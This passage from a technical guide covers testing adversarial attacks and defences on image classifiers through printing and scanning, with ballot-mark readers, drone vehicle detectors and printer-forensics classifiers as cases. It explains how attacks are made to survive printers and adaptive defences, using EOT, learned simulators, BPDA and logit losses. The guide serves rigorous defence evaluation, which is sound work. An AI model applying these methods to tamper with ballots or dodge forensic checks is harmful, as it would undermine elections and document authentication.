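The tester can print the clean and attacked versions of each source image on the same sheet, as in the 2016 phone-camera experiment. The tester should also vary where each version goes on the sheet, because toner and banding differ across a page.

### Can an attack work better on paper than as a file?

Comparing attacked files with their prints shows what the channel does to a particular perturbation. The digital success rate is often, but not always, an upper limit on the printed one. Both ballot studies suggest such a limit by describing the digital test as the attacker's best case.

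Kamal and colleagues tested a sparse attack that can change up to 20 pixels in a bubble, each by at most 64/255. Under this attack, CaiT's robust accuracy was 99.7% on files but 91.9% on prints. CaiT classified 99.4% of clean prints correctly. It therefore made 3 errors per 1,000 attacked files, 6 per 1,000 clean prints and 81 per 1,000 attacked prints.

If printing had only added its own errors to those of the attack, there would have been about 9 errors per 1,000, not 81. The error rate was 7.5 percentage points higher than for clean prints. An unexplained difference between sheets, like the 2.8 points for VGG-16, could account for part of this excess but probably not all of it. The late successes against CaiT in the earlier study are a smaller example of such an excess, because CaiT misread no clean prints in that test.

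One possible explanation is that the effects of the attack and the printer add up. Suppose a classifier gives each bubble a score and labels it marked once the score reaches 10. An attack raises a blank bubble's score from 0 to 7, and darkening in the printer adds 4. Neither is enough alone, but together they raise the score to 11 and the label changes. The digital test misses this kind of success because it measures the attack without the printer.

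Twenty randomly placed specks might also have pushed some darkened bubbles over the threshold. Neither ballot study reports a printed control with random specks, so it is unclear how much of the 7.5 points came from optimising the choice of pixels and how much from adding specks at all.

### Choosing a matched control

Random noise is the easiest control to make. The tester moves every pixel up or down by the attack's full budget ε and chooses each direction by coin toss. Before any clipping, this noise has the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 size as an attack that uses the whole budget on every pixel.

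But it is a weak control, as the linear SVM from the ballot studies shows. This classifier multiplies each of the 2,000 pixels by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. An attacker moves each pixel in whichever direction raises the sum, so the total change is

ε · Σ|wᵢ|.

With random directions, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical total is only

ε · √(Σwᵢ²).

If all the weights were equally large, the attack would move the sum about 45 times (√2000) as far as typical random noise. Even a poorly optimised attack should therefore beat random noise on digital files.

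Printing can weaken the control further, because independent noise in every pixel is all fine detail, which printing can blur. On white paper, clipping also makes the noise darken the bubble, because pixels that are already white can only get darker. Classifiers of ballot marks respond to darkness, so a control that is darker or lighter than the attack is a poor match.

A tester can make a control that matches the attack more closely by reusing its perturbation. Mirroring the perturbation from left to right preserves its size by every measure, its total darkness and its mixture of fine and coarse detail. However, an empty bubble is nearly symmetrical, so the mirrored version may still fool the classifier. Cutting the perturbation into blocks and shuffling them breaks up the pattern more thoroughly, but creates new edges between the blocks. With either method, the tester has to check that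 clipping has not changed the size of the control.

### Subtracting the control

Net attack success is the attack's success rate minus the rate of its matched control:

net attack success = success rate of the attack − success rate of the control.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, use this formula throughout. They optimised vehicle-roof decals to make a drone's image-recognition software miss the vehicle. Their rates come from simulated camera views, not scans, and a small test with printed decals on model cars did not detect an effect.

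The researchers pasted each two-metre-square decal into 2,534 rendered views of three vehicles. As a control, they pasted an ordinary, unoptimised cargo marking of the same size onto the vehicles in the same views. They tested segmentation programs, which outline a vehicle pixel by pixel, and detectors, which draw a box around it. A view was eligible for a given program only if that program found the vehicle when it had no decal. The next table shows the results for a decal limited to colours their printer could reproduce.

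| Program | Type | Attack | Control | Net (points) | Control as share of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 76.8% | 17.3% | 59.6 | 23% |
| CLIPSeg, given the prompt "a car" | Segmentation | 43.3% | 32.6% | 10.6 | 75% |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 12.7% | 0.1% | 12.7 | 1% |
| FCOS | Detector | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4 | 92% |
| RetinaNet | Detector | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 | 67% |
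| YOLOv8n | Detector | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5 | 90% |
| Faster R-CNN | Detector | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8 | 38% |

Subtracting the rounded rates sometimes gives a result that differs by 0.1 from the net figure. DeepLabv3-R101 found the vehicle in only 27% of the clean views, so its high rates apply to a small part of the test set.

For most of the detectors, the unoptimised marking accounts for most of the attack's apparent success. Shrestha and colleagues put its share at between one half and nine tenths, but in their figures for Faster R-CNN it is only a little over a third. The raw rate alone can be misleading. CLIPSeg's raw rate of 43.3% is more than three times SegFormer-B0's 12.7%, but its net rate is lower.

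The net rate depends heavily on the control. A plain grey square of the same size fooled SegFormer-B0 in 8.2% of views, whereas the cargo marking did so in only 0.1%. Using the grey square as the control lowers net attack success against this program from 12.7 to 4.5 points. Comparing the attack with the cargo marking measures what optimisation adds to an ordinary decal, while comparing it with the grey square measures what the attack adds to covering part of the roof.

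The choice of control can even reverse the conclusion. One vehicle, a box truck, had a featureless roof, much of which the software missed in clean views. Any object on the roof helped the software recognise the truck. The researchers measured the overlap between the truck's predicted and true outlines on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the grey square raised the overlap by 0.085, the optimised decal by 0.128 and the cargo marking by 0.153. The optimised decal therefore made the truck harder to recognise than the cargo marking did, but easier to recognise than the grey square did. A tester should choose the control before seeing the results and explain the choice.

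A net rate also doesn't show how many images gave different results under the attack and the control. Suppose that, out of 100 images, both succeed on 5, only the attack succeeds on 25 and only the control succeeds on 5. The attack's rate is 30% and the control's is 10%, so the net rate is 20 points, which is less than the 25% of images on which only the attack succeeded. The net rate is (b − c)/n, where b is the number of images on which only the attack succeeds, c is the number on which only the control succeeds and n is the total number of images. Reporting b and c as well as the net rate shows how often the two disagree in each direction.

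Shrestha and colleagues point out that tests of defences need the control too, although they tested no defence themselves. A hypothetical defence that made FCOS ignore anything stuck to a roof could lower both the attack's 5.3% and the control's 4.9% to zero. The raw success rate would fall by 5.3 points, but net attack success would fall by only 0.4 points. The defence would be useful, but mainly because it copes with ordinary objects.

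### Defended and undefended, digital and printed

To find out what a defence contributes on paper, the tester needs success rates for four combinations. The figures below are invented.

| | Digital files | Printed and scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended classifier | 95% | 30% |
| Defended classifier | 60% | 10% |

Printing and scanning alone lower the attack's success rate from 95% to 30%, and the defence lowers it further to 10%. For a system that always reads paper, the relevant comparison is between 30% and 10%, so the defence lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points. Leaving out the 30% figure could make the defence seem responsible for the full 85-point drop.

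On digital files, the same defence lowers the attack success rate by 35 percentage points, a larger drop than on printed images. Proportionally, however, the defence helps more on printed images, where it cuts the success rate by two thirds, compared with only 37% on digital files. Both summaries are correct, so a report should give the success rates with and without the defence for both printed and digital images and let readers compare them.

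Each of the four rates also needs its own matched control. If the control fooled the undefended classifier on 6% of prints and the defended one on 4%, the net rates for prints would be 24 and 6 points. The defence would then have reduced the effect of optimisation by 18 points, and the other 2 points of its gain would come from greater resistance to any disturbance of that size.

Both ballot studies tested only two of the four combinations. The researchers gave attacked files directly to the classifier but passed every scan through a denoiser first. The denoiser may therefore have caused part of the fall in the success rate against VGG-16 in the 2025 study, but its effect can't be separated from that of printing using the published figures. The researchers could test the other two combinations without printing anything more, by classifying the existing scans without the denoiser and the attacked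 files after denoising. Clean scans would need the same treatment.

The attack on the undefended classifier must also be as thorough as the attack on the defended one. Otherwise, a difference in their results may reflect how hard the tester tried. Using the same number of optimisation steps for both does not guarantee equal thoroughness. Kamal and colleagues started each attack with simple settings and the largest budget. If the classifier still read any images correctly, they changed the settings, for example by adding steps, until its accuracy reached zero. They then kept those settings for the smaller budgets. For the ℓ∞ attack, CaiT needed 1,500 steps, and the other three classifiers needed 500.

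Identical attack settings can make a comparison misleading, as Shrestha and colleagues found when they attacked two segmentation programs that differed only in their underlying network. The attack on the program built on the Swin-T network succeeded in 0.5% of views, compared with 0.3% for the control, so the program looked almost immune. But the optimisation had failed to converge. When the researchers changed the loss function and how they encoded the decal, the success rate rose to 5.9%. Equal effort therefore means applying the same tuning procedure to both versions of a classifier, with the same perturbation budget, the same number of prints and the same freedom to choose the best one.

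### What the defence costs on clean prints

A defence can lower the attack success rate by making the classifier useless. If the classifier labelled every bubble blank, no attack could make a blank bubble read as marked, but the classifier would miss every vote. The tester therefore has to measure how the defence affects accuracy on clean prints of both blank and marked bubbles.

Clean files are no substitute. The denoiser in the 2025 study shows how far the two can differ.

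| Classifier | Files, without denoiser | Files, with denoiser | Prints, without denoiser | Prints, with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 93.7% | 91.3% | 80.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 100% | 99.8% | 76.4% | 99.6% |
| Twins | 100% | 100% | 85.5% | 100% |

The denoiser lowers the SVM's accuracy by 2.4 points on files but raises it by 11.8 points on prints. A defence trained only on digital images could instead leave accuracy unchanged on files and lower it substantially on prints.

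The clean prints should also include difficult cases. Mahmood and colleagues trained one set of classifiers only on clearly blank or filled bubbles, and another on a dataset that also had artificial marks close to the boundary between the two. At 16/255, CaiT's digital robust accuracy was 100% with the simpler training and 50% with the harder training. Printed attacks were also ineffective against the classifiers with simpler training. These results alone would make simpler training look like an excellent defence.

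On a validation set that included ambiguous marks, CaiT's clean accuracy was 78.6% with the simpler training and 92.0% with the harder training. On bubbles that were clearly blank or filled, both versions scored above 99.9%, so a clean test using only those bubbles would have missed the difference. These accuracies were measured on digital files. Both ballot studies printed only clearly blank or filled bubbles, so their clean print results do not show how well the classifiers would read a cross or a stray pen mark on paper.

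A loss of clean accuracy can also distort the attack success rate by shrinking the eligible set. Suppose an undefended classifier labels 98 of 100 clean prints correctly, and the attack fools it on 30 of those 98, a success rate of 31%. With the defence, the classifier labels only 90 clean prints correctly. The eight it now gets wrong are among the 30 on which the attack succeeded before, and the attack still succeeds on the other 22. The success rate falls to 22/90, or 24%, although the classifier mislabels the same 32 attacked prints as before. To prevent this distortion, the tester can compare the two versions only on images that both label correctly as clean prints. In this example, the attack fools both versions on 22 of those 90 images, so the defence shows no benefit against the attack and adds eight errors on clean prints.

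## How is an attack built to survive both the printer and the defence?

A defence can look strong simply because the attacker prepared for neither the printer nor the defence. An attack is channel-aware if the attacker optimised it to survive printing and scanning. It is defence-adaptive if the attacker optimised it against the complete defended system, including any pre-processing. An attack can have either property without the other, and the possible explanations for its failure depend on which properties it has.

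| Channel-aware? | Defence-adaptive? | What may explain a low success rate on defended prints |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Printing, the defence or both stopped an attack that prepared for neither |
| Yes | No | The defence stopped an attacker who made no attempt to get past it |
| No | Yes | Printing destroyed an attack that might have beaten the defence |
| Yes | Yes | The defence may be strong, if the optimisation worked |

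Only the last combination tests the defence properly. The attacker also has to plan for the printer and the defence together, because they can call for different perturbations. For example, a few heavily changed pixels may survive printing, but a filter that removes isolated specks would erase them. A broad, faint pattern might pass the filter but disappear in the printer's halftone.

The printed attacks by Mahmood and colleagues mostly belong in the first row, because they took into account resizing but not toner, scanner noise or the denoiser.

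Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, also require that the attacker construct an adaptive attack after the developer has completely specified the defence. If the developer changes the defence in response to the test, the tester has to build a new attack.

### Optimising over many simulated prints

The usual way to make an attack channel-aware is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). An ordinary attack looks for a perturbation that works on one exact image. EOT looks for one that works on average over many distorted copies of it. For a printed image, the attacker solves

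maximise over δ: E_T [ L( f(T(x + δ)), y ) ], subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label, L is the loss, and E_T is the average over random simulations of the print-and-scan channel T. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead maximises the average log-probability of the target label. The 2017 paper limits the average difference between T(x + δ) and T(x), the images that reach the classifier. The version above instead limits the change to the file, which matches how the ballot studies state their budgets.

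In each optimisation step, the attacker simulates, say, ten prints and scans of the current attacked file, each with its own random shift, darkness and noise. The attacker runs the classifier on all ten copies and computes how each pixel of the file affects the loss for each copy. The attacker then averages these ten gradients, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the average loss, and trims any change that exceeds the budget. The next step uses ten new simulations, so the perturbation can't depend on quirks of the old ones.

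Athalye and his co-authors tried this on 1,000 photographs, with a random target label for each. Their simulated distortions included rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, changes of scale, shifts, lightening or darkening, and noise. They then tested each attacked photograph under 1,000 random distortions, and the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of cases on average. These distortions came from the same ranges that the attack had used, and nobody printed the photographs. For a physical test, they 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier gave the target label for 82% of the turtle photographs and 59% of the baseball ones. This test used a camera rather than a scanner, but it illustrates why success in simulation is not enough.

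### Too narrow or too wide

If the simulated distortions cover too narrow a range, the perturbation may depend on conditions that real prints don't meet. A crop that is off by half a pixel cancels one-pixel stripes but barely weakens ten-pixel ones. An attacker whose simulation never shifts the crop has no reason to prefer the wider stripes.

Simulating too wide a range of distortions wastes the perturbation budget. Against a linear classifier whose weights follow the same stripes, a simulated shift of five pixels removes the whole effect of even the ten-pixel stripes, so the attacker must find a broader pattern. If registration software keeps the real error below one pixel, the attacker has given up good perturbations to survive a shift that never happens. Athalye and his co-authors found that a wider range of distortions generally requires a larger perturbation. In the extreme case of a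 distortion that replaces every pixel with a random value, no perturbation can work.

EOT gives no guarantee outside the simulated range, although some robustness may carry over. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) optimised attacks to withstand only random Gaussian noise, but they also had lower destruction rates than ordinary attacks under other digital transformations. That is encouraging for an attacker with an imperfect simulation, though those transformations did not include printing.

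### Three ways to model the channel

The simplest simulation applies hand-coded distortions such as blur, noise, rotation and brightness changes. It takes little compute and its gradients are easy to calculate, but the tester has to guess the range of each distortion. Settings borrowed from camera experiments usually include rotations that a scanner never produces and leave out halftoning.

A tester can replace some of the guesses with measurements by printing a chart of known grey levels on several sheets, scanning them, and recording the average result and its spread. Shrestha and colleagues took a similar approach to colour, restricting their vehicle decals to colours they had measured on their own printer. A single table of average colours is not enough if the printer varies from sheet to sheet. The 2017 EOT paper therefore treated colour error as random and let each colour channel vary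 by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3. The researchers expected that a more detailed model of the printer would have allowed smaller perturbations.

A neural network can also learn to simulate the print-and-scan channel from pairs of files and their scans. It may capture textures that nobody has written down as a formula, and it is differentiable, so the attacker can compute gradients through it. But it learns only the set of machines that produced its examples, and it may miss rare faults. The 10,000 pairs of bubbles that Mahmood and colleagues used to train their denoiser could also be used to train this simulator, with the file as the input and the scan as the desired output.

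An attacker without access to the classifier's weights can train the substitute model on printed and scanned bubbles, as Acharya and colleagues did. With an ℓ1 budget of 20, their attack left VGG-16 with a robust accuracy of 56.0% on prints, compared with 82.0% on files. The digital test used a substitute trained on files, so the two figures come from different attacks and don't show that printing made the attack stronger.

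Training the substitute on prints was not enough by itself. With an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, the same procedure left VGG-16 at 99.8% on prints. The ℓ1 attack may have worked because the substitute was trained on prints, because ℓ1 perturbations print well, or both. Printing the ℓ1 attack made with the file-trained substitute would separate these explanations.

The tester can check any print-and-scan simulation by sending the same attacked files through it and through the real machines, then comparing the labels. If the attack succeeds in simulation but fails on paper, the simulation is missing something that affects the attack. If it fails in both, the cause may be the optimisation, the perturbation budget or the defence.

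### Gradients through a halftone

Halftoning makes gradient-based attacks harder because each dot is either printed or left blank. Suppose a printer puts down toner at a dot position only when the grey value is above 0.50. Raising the value from 0.40 to 0.41 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to adjust the value. Over an area of many dots, however, a darker grey does produce more toner.

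Athalye, Carlini and Wagner get round this problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real, non-differentiable step when computing the classifier's output, and substitutes a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. The simplest approximation assumes that the step returns its input unchanged. If g is the awkward step and g(x) is close to x, then

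∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

This special case is called the straight-through estimator. The approximation should be used only to calculate the gradient. When the researchers also used it to compute the output, the attack became much weaker or failed completely. Even when BPDA works, it often needs more steps than an attack using the exact gradient, because each step is slightly wrong.

A real printer can replace g. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) printed the attacked images at every step on an office colour laser printer and photographed them with a phone. They computed the loss from the photographs and used the straight-through estimator for the gradient. Each sheet held six images, and the experiment took 113 printouts.

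At a budget of 4/255, an ordinary iterative attack left three of the six images correctly classified in the photographs, while the attack with the printer in the loop left none. Three of the latter's six images were still classified correctly as digital files, so an attacker who printed only the files that worked digitally would have discarded half of the images that worked in print. The result shows that a faint perturbation can survive printing when the optimisation takes the printer into account. However, the test covered only six images, used a camera rather than a scanner, and included only one photograph of each final printout.

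The straight-through estimator can get the direction of the gradient wrong if the device blurs neighbouring pixels together. Xu and colleagues argue that the direction is always right, because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph, but with blur it brightens the neighbouring pixels too. Suppose each scan pixel takes 40% of its value from the matching file pixel and 30% from the neighbour on either side. Suppose also that the loss rises by 1 for each unit of brightness added to the middle scan pixel, and falls by 1 for each unit added to either of its neighbours. Brightening the middle file pixel by one unit then changes the loss by 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.2, although the straight-through estimate is +1. A better approximation for a scanner would include its blur. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment causes similar errors.

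### Hiding the printer from a printer detector

The forgery test by Purnekar and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its weak attacks, is the most detailed trial of a trained simulator with a real printer and scanner. Their forger scans a printed page, adds a perturbation that hides the printer's traces from a classifier, and reprints the page on the same machine. Reprinting adds fresh traces on top of the perturbation, which can restore the evidence the attack removed. Most attacks only have to keep their perturbation intact, but this one must also anticipate the new traces.

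The classifier votes across the ten patches with the highest energy, which roughly means the strongest variation. A plain reprint had fooled an earlier version, so its developers retrained it on reprinted pages. The attackers had full access to the retrained classifier, so their attack is defence-adaptive, with the retraining as the defence. EOT also makes the attack channel-aware.

They built two simulators, both generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network is trained to generate images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Their Pix2Pix model learned from files paired with aligned scans, and training also penalised pixel-by-pixel differences between its output and the real scan. Their CycleGAN model, which needed no pairs, used one network to turn files into scans and another to turn scans back into files. Training penalised any difference between the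 original image and the result of both conversions.

The researchers trained both simulators on 100 face images, printed and scanned with the same printer and scanner models as in the later test. They cut these into small patches, which gave 4,678 aligned pairs for Pix2Pix and 4,914 patches for CycleGAN. They dropped patches that they could not align well, so the Pix2Pix training data contained few badly aligned pairs. Both simulators would otherwise always return the same output for the same input, so the researchers added random noise to the input to imitate the variation between prints.

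The simulated scans scored 0.84 for Pix2Pix and 0.87 for CycleGAN on a standard similarity measure where 1 means identical. These scores don't show whether an attack that works through the simulator will also work when printed.

The test set was 20 documents, each cut into 81 patches. Before the attack, the classifier identified the printer of all 20 documents and of 1,415 of the 1,620 patches. The researchers used two attack methods. I-FGSM is the basic iterative method from the 2016 phone-camera experiment, and Carlini & Wagner (C&W) is an optimisation that balances the size of the perturbation against its effect. They ran each method in three setups: alone, with EOT over hand-written distortions, and with EOT over both those distortions and the simulators. They printed the results at 1200 dpi on glossy paper and scanned them at 600 dpi.

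| Attack | Budget (pixel scale 0 to 1) | Typical change (of 255 grey levels) | Success on all eligible patches | Success on ten highest-energy patches | Documents misattributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0.03 | 4 | 27.2% | 15.5% | 2 of 20 |
| I-FGSM with EOT | 0.15 | 25 | 75.3% | 33.5% | 5 of 20 |
| I-FGSM with EOT and simulators | 0.40 | 56 | 85.8% | 69.0% | 14 of 20 |
| C&W | 0.10 | 5 | 22.8% | 14.0% | 2 of 20 |
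| C&W with EOT | 0.15 | 27 | 64.9% | 28.0% | 4 of 20 |
| C&W with EOT and simulators | 0.40 | 63 | 79.9% | 56.5% | 13 of 20 |

The typical changes are approximate conversions from the signal-to-noise ratios that the paper reports for successfully attacked patches before reprinting.

With the simulators, I-FGSM's success rate rose by about 10 percentage points on all eligible patches, but doubled on the patches that decide the vote. The researchers attribute the improvement to the simulators, but their design doesn't allow that conclusion because the perturbation budget also grew from 0.15 to 0.40. A larger perturbation might have hidden the traces without any simulator. Running EOT with hand-written distortions at 0.40 would show whether the simulators were responsible.

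The paper also gives no error rate for two controls, documents printed again without a perturbation and documents with an unoptimised change of the same size. Typical changes were 56 grey levels, so an unoptimised change might also cause many patches to be misclassified. People would easily see changes of that size, so the 14 misattributed documents do not show that a forger could escape notice.

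The hand-written distortions were a poor match for a flatbed scanner. They rotated every simulated copy by between 2 and 10 degrees, so they never included a page lying straight on the glass. At 10 degrees, the corner of a patch 224 pixels wide moves by about 28 pixels. EOT might therefore have done better with realistic ranges, even without a simulator.

The researchers also applied the method to a licence-plate detector. They used I-FGSM and the CycleGAN simulator to change only the plate area in 20 pictures of cars. They then printed the pictures, laid them on a table and photographed them with a handheld phone. The simulator had been trained on scans, although the test used a camera. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the plate.

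| | I-FGSM | With EOT | With EOT and simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 16/255 | 16/255 | 48/255 |
| Optimisation steps | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Simulated copies per step | None | 15 | 15 |
| Success on files | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Success on photographs of prints | Not reported | 11 of 19 | 14 of 19 |

The rates for photographs, 57.9% and 73.7%, cover only attacks that had already worked on files. They differ by three plates, and the attack with the simulator had three times the budget and 50% more steps. The paper doesn't report how often the detector missed unaltered plates in photographs of prints. This test therefore provides even less evidence for the simulator than the scanner test does.

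### Adding the defence to the optimisation

To make the attack defence-adaptive as well, the attacker includes every defensive step in the simulated route from file to label. If D is a denoiser and R is a step that the defender randomises, the problem becomes

maximise over δ: E_{T,R} [ L( f(R(D(T(x + δ)))), y ) ], subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The denoiser receives a scan, so it comes after T. An attacker who applies it to the clean file instead will optimise against inputs that the denoiser never receives in use.

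A neural denoiser such as those in the ballot studies is differentiable, so the attacker can compute the gradient through the denoiser and classifier as if they were one network. Steps such as JPEG compression or rounding to a few grey levels lack a usable gradient, but the attacker can approximate one with the straight-through estimator. If the system rejects suspicious sheets and a rejection counts as a failed attack, the attacker's objective also has to penalise perturbations that trigger rejection.

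A randomised defence behaves differently each time it runs, for example by resizing every image by a random amount. The attacker may know how the defender draws these amounts, but not which one a given sheet will get. EOT handles this the same way as printer noise. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library for testing classifiers. One of its components averages predictions and gradients over random transformations, whether they come from a defence or from digitising a physical image.

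Averaging gradients over several random draws matters because a single draw can point the wrong way. Suppose the average gradient for a pixel is 1, and single draws follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 3. A single draw then has the wrong sign 37% of the time, while the average of ten draws has the wrong sign 15% of the time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that ten draws per step gave useful gradients against one randomised defence.

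The attacker also has to make new random draws at each step. If the attacker reuses a small fixed set, the perturbation may work only for that set, and the defence will look stronger than it is. For a printed image, the attacker should draw the print-and-scan distortions and the defender's random choices together. If the attacker averages over only one and keeps the other fixed, the perturbation won't be optimised for variation in the fixed one.

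### Other printers and scanners

An attack can overfit to a printer and scanner just as it can to a fixed set of random draws. A simulator learns the dot pattern and tone curve of the machines that supplied its training data. The overfitting gets worse if the tester keeps adjusting the attack until it works on one scanner. The tester should therefore reserve at least one device for the final test and not use it to train the simulator or choose settings.

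The threat model determines which device to hold out of training. In Purnekar and colleagues' attack, the forger has to reprint on the same printer, so training the simulator on that printer is realistic. But the scanner may belong to whoever checks the document, and the test used the same scanner model as the training data. Their success rates therefore apply to a forger who knows the scanner model and can obtain samples from it. An attacker who prints ballots is in a similar position, because they control the press but not the election office's scanner.

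Holding out a scanner takes little extra work because the tester can scan the same sheets again. Holding out a printer takes more work because every image has to be printed again. *Printed and Scanned* (2026) tested software that detects morphed passport photographs, which blend the faces of two people. It repeated the scanning on a second machine at both 300 and 600 dpi to see whether the effects were specific to one scanner. The study is about ordinary print-and-scan damage, but the same design works for attacks.

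The defence can overfit too. A denoiser trained on one scanner may damage clean images from another, so each held-out device needs its own clean-print baseline and a run of the attack against the undefended classifier. If the attack fails on the new device even without the defence, it doesn't transfer to that device, and the test gives no information about the defence.

### Stating the attack effort

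One defence can look better than another because it was attacked with less effort. In the licence-plate test, the plain attack needed 30 gradient calculations per image, EOT needed 600, and EOT with the simulator needed 900. A report that gave only the number of steps, which rose from 30 to 60, would hide most of this difference. The tester should state the budget and the number of steps, simulated copies per step, restarts from new random positions, settings tried, classifier queries and test prints.

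An attack that needs BPDA or averaging may take more steps, and a fixed limit on steps would make the defence look more robust just because it slows the attacker down. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that it makes no sense to limit the attacker's computing power artificially, for example to fewer than several thousand steps. Two defences are equally robust if attacks on them succeed equally often, even if one attack takes one second per image and the other takes ten.

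For each defence, a tester can increase the steps, copies and restarts until the attack's success rate on simulated prints stops rising. These prints should be separate from those used in the optimisation. The tester can then report the final settings and how much the last increase raised the success rate.

The threat model can reasonably limit the number of prints and queries. An attacker may have weeks of computing time but only one chance to submit a document, or a few chances to query the classifier. These limits should be the same for every defence in the comparison and for the undefended classifier.

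Acharya and colleagues found that the Square attack, which uses the classifier's probabilities, was the most effective of their black-box attacks on files, and suggested that this extra information explained its lead. But they allowed it 60,000 queries, compared with 10,000 for each of the other query-based attacks, so the larger allowance may explain some or all of its advantage.

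## Does a low success rate show a strong defence or a weak attack?

A low success rate does not by itself show that a defence is strong, because another perturbation within the same budget might have worked. The measured rate is therefore a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. If an attack causes errors that its control does not, however, the classifier is vulnerable.

To state this exactly, let vᵢ = 1 if at least one perturbation within the budget achieves the attacker's goal on image i, and 0 if none does. The vulnerable share of the eligible set E is V = Σ vᵢ / |E|. An attack a can succeed only where a suitable perturbation exists, so its success rate Sₐ satisfies

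Sₐ ≤ V.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. When images are printed, the same file may succeed on one print and fail on the next, so vᵢ becomes the highest probability of success that any permitted perturbation has on image i. Sₐ can then exceed V by chance in a particular batch of prints, but its expected value can't.

Nobody can find V by trying every perturbation. With a budget of 16/255, each of a bubble's 2,000 pixels can take up to 33 grey levels, which allows about 10³⁰³⁷ different files. Random sampling doesn't help much either. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it deliberately may find it quickly. They call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works.

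### How rounding can hide a weakness

An attack can fail because of gradient masking, where adversarial images exist but the gradients the attack follows are useless for finding them. The classifier then looks robust. Some defences cause this on purpose, including k-Winners-Take-All, one of thirteen defences examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). It keeps only the k largest values in a layer of the network and sets the others to zero. A small change to the image can alter which values remain, so the output jumps and the gradient is a poor guide to the output for nearby images.

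The ballot classifiers had no such defence, but Mahmood and colleagues still found gradient masking in several of them. They traced it to rounding. The last layer of each network produces two scores, called logits, one for "marked" and one for "blank". The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zₖ).

Most attacks are designed to raise the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability. The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is p − y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y is the correct label, written as (1, 0) for a marked image. The researchers calculated this gradient by hand for two similar-looking marks that ResNet-20 had classified.

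| | Mark A | Mark B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for "marked" and "blank" | 49.218 and −48.582 | 18.516 and −18.059 |
| Probability of "blank" before rounding | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Cross-entropy gradient | Exactly zero | Tiny, but not zero |

Ordinary 32-bit numbers keep their full precision only down to about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. For mark A, the computer rounded the probability of "blank" to zero and the probability of "marked" to one, so p − y became (0, 0). Each earlier layer multiplies its gradient by this result, so the gradient was zero for every pixel. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so the tiny gradient for mark B is as useful as a large one, but the zero gradient for mark A is useless because zero has no sign.

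The researchers avoided the problem by computing the loss directly from the logits:

L = −(z_correct − z_other).

For mark A, this loss is −97.8. Raising the other logit by one always raises the loss by one, however confident the classifier is. The formula is adapted from the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which needs at least three classes.

The next table shows how the choice of loss changed ResNet-20's robust accuracy on image files, half showing blank bubbles and half showing filled ones. The attack was APGD (Auto Projected Gradient Descent), an iterative method that adjusts its own step size. "Harder" training included artificial marks near the boundary between blank and marked.

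| Training and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Harder, logits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Simpler, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Simpler, logits | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |

With the harder training, a tester who used only the cross-entropy attack at a budget of 16/255 would have reported a robust accuracy of 64.7% for a classifier that a better attack fools every time. With the simpler training, robust accuracy at the same budget was 100% under the cross-entropy attack and 99.5% under the better one. Gradient masking therefore makes the test uninformative. The classifier may be weak or strong, and the tester needs another attack to find out which.

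With the harder training, a similar attack, PGD (Projected Gradient Descent), left 16.6% of the images correctly classified at every budget. In a separate sample of 1,000 bubbles, 179 (17.9%) had a zero gradient at the first step. The similar proportions suggest that PGD never moved away from its starting point on the images that stayed correctly classified, which would explain why a larger budget made no difference.

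Gradient masking also depends on how a particular network was trained. When Kamal and colleagues trained a new ResNet-20, cross-entropy attacks reduced its accuracy to zero at the full budget. Their CaiT kept 1.7% accuracy despite extensive tuning of the attack, so they switched to the logit loss too.

### The same attack on paper

Mahmood and colleagues used the logit loss for their printed attacks, so the zero gradients can't explain the results. At 16/255, their attack fooled all six classifiers on all 500 blank bubbles when the images were tested as digital files. The table shows the share of bubbles that each classifier still labelled correctly after printing and scanning.

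| Classifier | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 98.4% | 22.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
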